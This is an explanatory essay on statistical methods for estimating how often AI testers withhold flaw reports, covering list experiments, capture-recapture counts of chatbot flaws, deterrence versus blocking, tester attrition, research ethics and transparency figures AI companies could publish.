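### Surveys that hide individual answers

Company records can't reveal that someone found a flaw and kept quiet. A survey can, if people answer honestly. In a list experiment, respondents report only how many statements on a list are true of them, without saying which. One randomly chosen half might see these four:

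- I pay for a chatbot subscription.
- I have used a chatbot to write code.
- I have read an AI company's usage policy.
- I have compared two models on the same task.

Half the respondents see a list of statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half sees the same list plus "I decided not to report a harmful answer because I feared for my account". If the average count is 2.1 in the first half and 2.4 in the second, the difference of 0.3 implies that 30% of respondents withheld a report out of fear for their account. The statement must include the reason, because otherwise the estimate would also count people who were just busy.

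The list doesn't protect respondents to whom all five statements apply, because a count of five reveals every answer. Respondents to whom only the sensitive statement applies may also hesitate to answer "one". A good list therefore mixes common experiences with rare ones.

Hiding the answers makes the estimate much less precise. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculated that a list experiment typically needs 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question asked of 2,000. With 1,000 respondents and the typical spread of answers they found, the 30% estimate would have a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on only one, halves the variance.

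Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments with direct questions and found that people's reluctance to answer truthfully usually distorted direct answers by less than 10 percentage points. They calculate that, in a survey of 1,000 people, a direct question gives a more accurate estimate than a list experiment unless the distortion exceeds about 5.5 points.

Whether testers would hide the truth depends on who is asking. Blair and colleagues argue that people distort their answers when they have in mind someone who could learn the answer, would prefer a different one, and could penalize them for it. An AI company surveying its own users could meet all of these conditions, so it has good reason to use a list experiment. A university running an anonymous survey can probably ask directly.

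Neither method stops exaggeration. A campaigner for safe harbours who wants a high total can add one to the count as easily as tick a box. The 30% is also a share of people, so someone who withheld one report out of ten has the same weight as someone who withheld all ten. List experiments are also poor at detecting differences. With 2,000 respondents, the difference between two groups of testers, such as those who know about a safe harbour and those who don't, would have to exceed 20 percentage points to be reliably detectable.

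### Estimating how many flaws exist

Two teams of testers could use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many faults a chatbot has. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them and checking how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes the method and notes that researchers also use it to count faults in software.

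Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The first team found 12 of the 30 flaws that the second team found, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100 in total. Together the teams found 58 different flaws, leaving about 42 that neither found. Chapman's formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives a total of 41 × 31 ÷ 13 − 1, or about 97.

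The company can compare this total with the number of flaws that the public has reported. If the public reported 25, about 75 are missing from the company's files. This gap is a poor measure of withheld reports, because most of the 75 may be flaws that no member of the public has found. If the company repeats the exercise after a policy change and the public reports a much smaller share of the flaws known to the company's teams, that drop is better evidence of withholding, although people may also have stopped looking.

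By planting flaws in a model, researchers can distinguish testers who don't find a flaw from those who find it but don't report it. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions injecting vulnerabilities to learn how often testers find them. An AI company could put a harmless flaw into a test version of its model and recruit outsiders to use it. If the logs show that 200 testers saw the flaw and 50 reported it, the reporting rate is 25%. If the rate is 40% in another group that was promised account protection, the promise probably brought out reports that people would otherwise have withheld.

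The estimate of 100 depends on every flaw being equally easy to find. Suppose there really are 100 flaws, and each team has a 70% chance of finding each of 40 easy ones but only a 10% chance of finding each of the other 60. Each team then finds about 34, with about 20 in common, and the formula gives an estimate of only 57. If the teams divide the work between them, they find few of the same flaws and the estimate is too high. *["Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization]*, among other works, describes both errors.

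Software inspectors have used the method for decades, often without being able to check its estimates. According to the same 2026 paper, Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested it where the true number was known, by estimating how many AI agent actions were missing from several incomplete logs. In the main test, the estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, excluding 23 others that Theodoro judged unsound.

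The method failed badly when records of actions that one log could never show were 20% more likely to go missing. The range then contained the true value only 19% of the time, and nothing in the output revealed the problem. AI testing could fail in the same way if both teams avoid prompts about nerve agents because they fear a ban. Both would miss the same flaws, and the estimate would leave those flaws out.

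Theodoro also found that inexact matching of records could ruin the result. Jailbreaks are hard to match because two differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness. In the example with 40 and 30 flaws, counting 16 matches instead of 12 lowers the estimate to 75, and counting 8 raises it to 150. Both teams would also need to test the same version of the model and its classifiers, which can change within weeks.

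A company with only one list of reports can count the flaws that appear on it once to estimate how likely users are to encounter an unknown flaw. If 20 of 500 reports describe a flaw that nobody else reported, the chance that the next encounter involves an unknown flaw is at most about 20 ÷ 500, or 4%. In simulations in *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026), this estimate met or exceeded the true figure at every sample size. But it relies on reports being a random sample of what users encounter, which they are not if people withhold the most incriminating ones.

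### Separating blocking, holding back, displacement and less misuse

A fall in answered requests can have several causes, and each should leave a different pattern in the data.

| Cause | Attempts, including blocked ones | The same people's use of other models | Harm outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| More blocking | Little change at first | Little change at first | May fall |
| Honest users hold back | Fall among users with a harmless history | Little change | Little change |
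| Honest users move elsewhere | Fall among users with a harmless history | Rises | Little change |
| Less misuse | Fall among accounts with signs of abuse | No rise | Falls |

In the earlier example, a company answered 1,000 requests a week for help with software vulnerabilities before the change and 600 after it. Suppose it logged 750 requests a week after the change and blocked 150 of them. Blocking explains 150 of the 400 missing answers, and people did not make the other 250 requests.

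To look for displacement, researchers could pay volunteers to share records of all the AI tools they use. If 40% of the volunteers' missing requests turn up on other models, displacement accounts for about 100 of the 250 missing requests. If the company also judges, from the accounts' earlier history, that 30 of the remaining 150 would have been misuse, that leaves 120 requests that honest people may have held back.

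The 120 is what remains after subtracting the other numbers, so it includes any errors in them. It also includes people who finished a project or went on holiday, so the company needs a comparison group that the change did not affect. For blocked attempts, counting tasks or people is safer than counting prompts, because someone who rewords a blocked request three times makes four attempts at one task.

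Traffic to alternative services can show whether users are leaving a monitored one, without access to anyone's private records. Festic and colleagues cite a study by Rosso and colleagues that found a marked rise in visits to the search engine DuckDuckGo starting in June 2013. Downloads of open-weight models would be a rough equivalent for AI, but they also jump when new models are released.

A company can separate deterrence from blocking by showing a monitoring notice to a randomly chosen group of users. The same classifiers screen users who see the notice and those who don't, so a difference in attempted requests must come from users' decisions. The company would still have to find out whether those who stopped had gone elsewhere and whether they had legitimate purposes.

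### People who drop out of the data

When the most cautious people leave, averages for those who remain can improve. Suppose a company has 200 cautious testers who each report one flaw a year and 50 bold ones who each report six. That is 500 reports, or an average of two per tester. After a wave of bans, 100 cautious testers quit and the others report as before. The company now gets only 400 reports from 150 testers, but a dashboard of reports per active tester would show an improvement, from 2 to about 2.7.

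Researchers can avoid losing track of testers who quit by choosing the group before the policy starts and keeping everyone in it. They should count a tester who closes their account as filing zero reports, not as missing data. They should list accounts the company closed separately, because the owners did not choose to stop.

This still leaves out people who would have started testing but never did. The number of first-time reporters each month gives some indication, especially if the total number of users is stable. Surveys can use conference lists or old publications to reach former testers whom a company's own customer list would miss.

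Studies also lose participants. Festic and colleagues began with 1,026 people and analysed only the 827 who answered most of the prompts. The remaining sample matched the population by age, sex and education, but that can't show whether the people who left were more uneasy about being watched than those who stayed.

### Studying fear of surveillance without adding to it

Most of these designs collect more data about people who may already feel watched. One example is the panel of volunteers who share records from all their AI tools. Testers who worry most about surveillance will refuse to join, so the panel will probably underestimate how many people hold back.

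Taking part in a study can also change behaviour. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said the study had made them think more about privacy and become more cautious about what they typed into chatbots. Participants in the Swiss experiment felt increasingly watched over the six weeks, but measurement alone did not cause this, because most of the prompts they received were about data collection.

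To reduce the risk of influencing the answers, Festic and colleagues told participants that the study was about online news and revealed its real purpose only at the end. A university ethics board had approved the plan. Concealment is harder to justify when an AI company studies its own customers, because those who later learn of the secret experiment have another reason to fear monitoring.

Collected conversations can also leak. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* reports that the chatbot provider WotNot accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs in 2024. A database that links jailbreak attempts to testers' names would interest criminals and could be used as evidence against the testers.

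Researchers can avoid much of this by collecting less. Many of the comparisons need only counts per person or per country, not the text of conversations. A university or another outside body could hold the records and give the company only totals. The company should also promise in writing not to use anything from the study for enforcement, except when a life is in imminent danger. Without that promise, joining the study would itself raise q, the perceived risk of a ban.

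An experiment with a frightening notice can do harm even if no data leak. In the example above, the group that saw the notice would send about 69 fewer reports, and one of the missing reports might have described a serious flaw. Testing a promise of protection is easier to defend because it would probably increase reports. If a company intends to introduce a stern warning anyway, showing it to half of its users first exposes fewer people than showing it to everyone at once.

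### Figures that companies could publish

Some useful evidence needs no experiment, because companies already have the records.

| Figure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Closures overturned | Closures reversed in each period, as a share of appeals and of all closures, separately for each reason |
| Time to restore | Days from the closure to a working account, along with the number of appeals still waiting |
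| Reporters sanctioned within 90 days | People who sent a flaw report and received a warning, suspension or closure in the next 90 days, compared with similar users who sent none |

Anthropic already publishes total bans, appeals and reversals. The first report, *Platform Security* (2025), lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024, so about 4% of appeals succeeded. Separate totals for cyber abuse would help show whether security researchers fare better or worse than other users.

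To estimate how many innocent people never appeal, a company could have outside reviewers re-examine a random sample of account closures. If they found 50 mistakes in 500 closures, the error rate would be about 10%, with a range of roughly 7% to 13%. This measured rate would replace the invented ones in the earlier base-rate example.

Anthropic promises to answer appeals only "as soon as we can". An average time to restore wrongly closed accounts would be misleading if it covered only the accounts already restored. If 60 accounts reopened after two days and 40 were still closed after two months, that average would be two days. The share of all appeals decided within 7, 30 and 90 days would include the people who are still waiting.

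No company mentioned here publishes how often it penalises people who report flaws, yet that figure is closest to what a hesitant tester wants to know. The fair comparison is with users who had a similar number of flagged requests but reported nothing, because testers trigger classifiers far more often than most people. Suppose 2,000 people report a flaw and 60 of them, or 3%, are sanctioned within 90 days. That looks like retaliation when compared with 0.1% of all users, but if 2.8% of the similarly flagged users were sanctioned, reporting itself added little risk.

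Even a good result would leave out testers who lost their accounts before they could report anything. A company could artificially improve the figure by waiting until day 91 to sanction reporters, so an outside auditor should occasionally check a longer period. If few people report flaws, the company should combine several months of data, because a count of one sanctioned reporter might identify that person.

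The European Union already requires a standard format for some moderation data. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) includes completed templates, although it covers only certain features of Claude. Regulators or companies could add these three figures to a similar template, using the same definitions across companies. A tester could then compare the risk at Anthropic with the risk at OpenAI.
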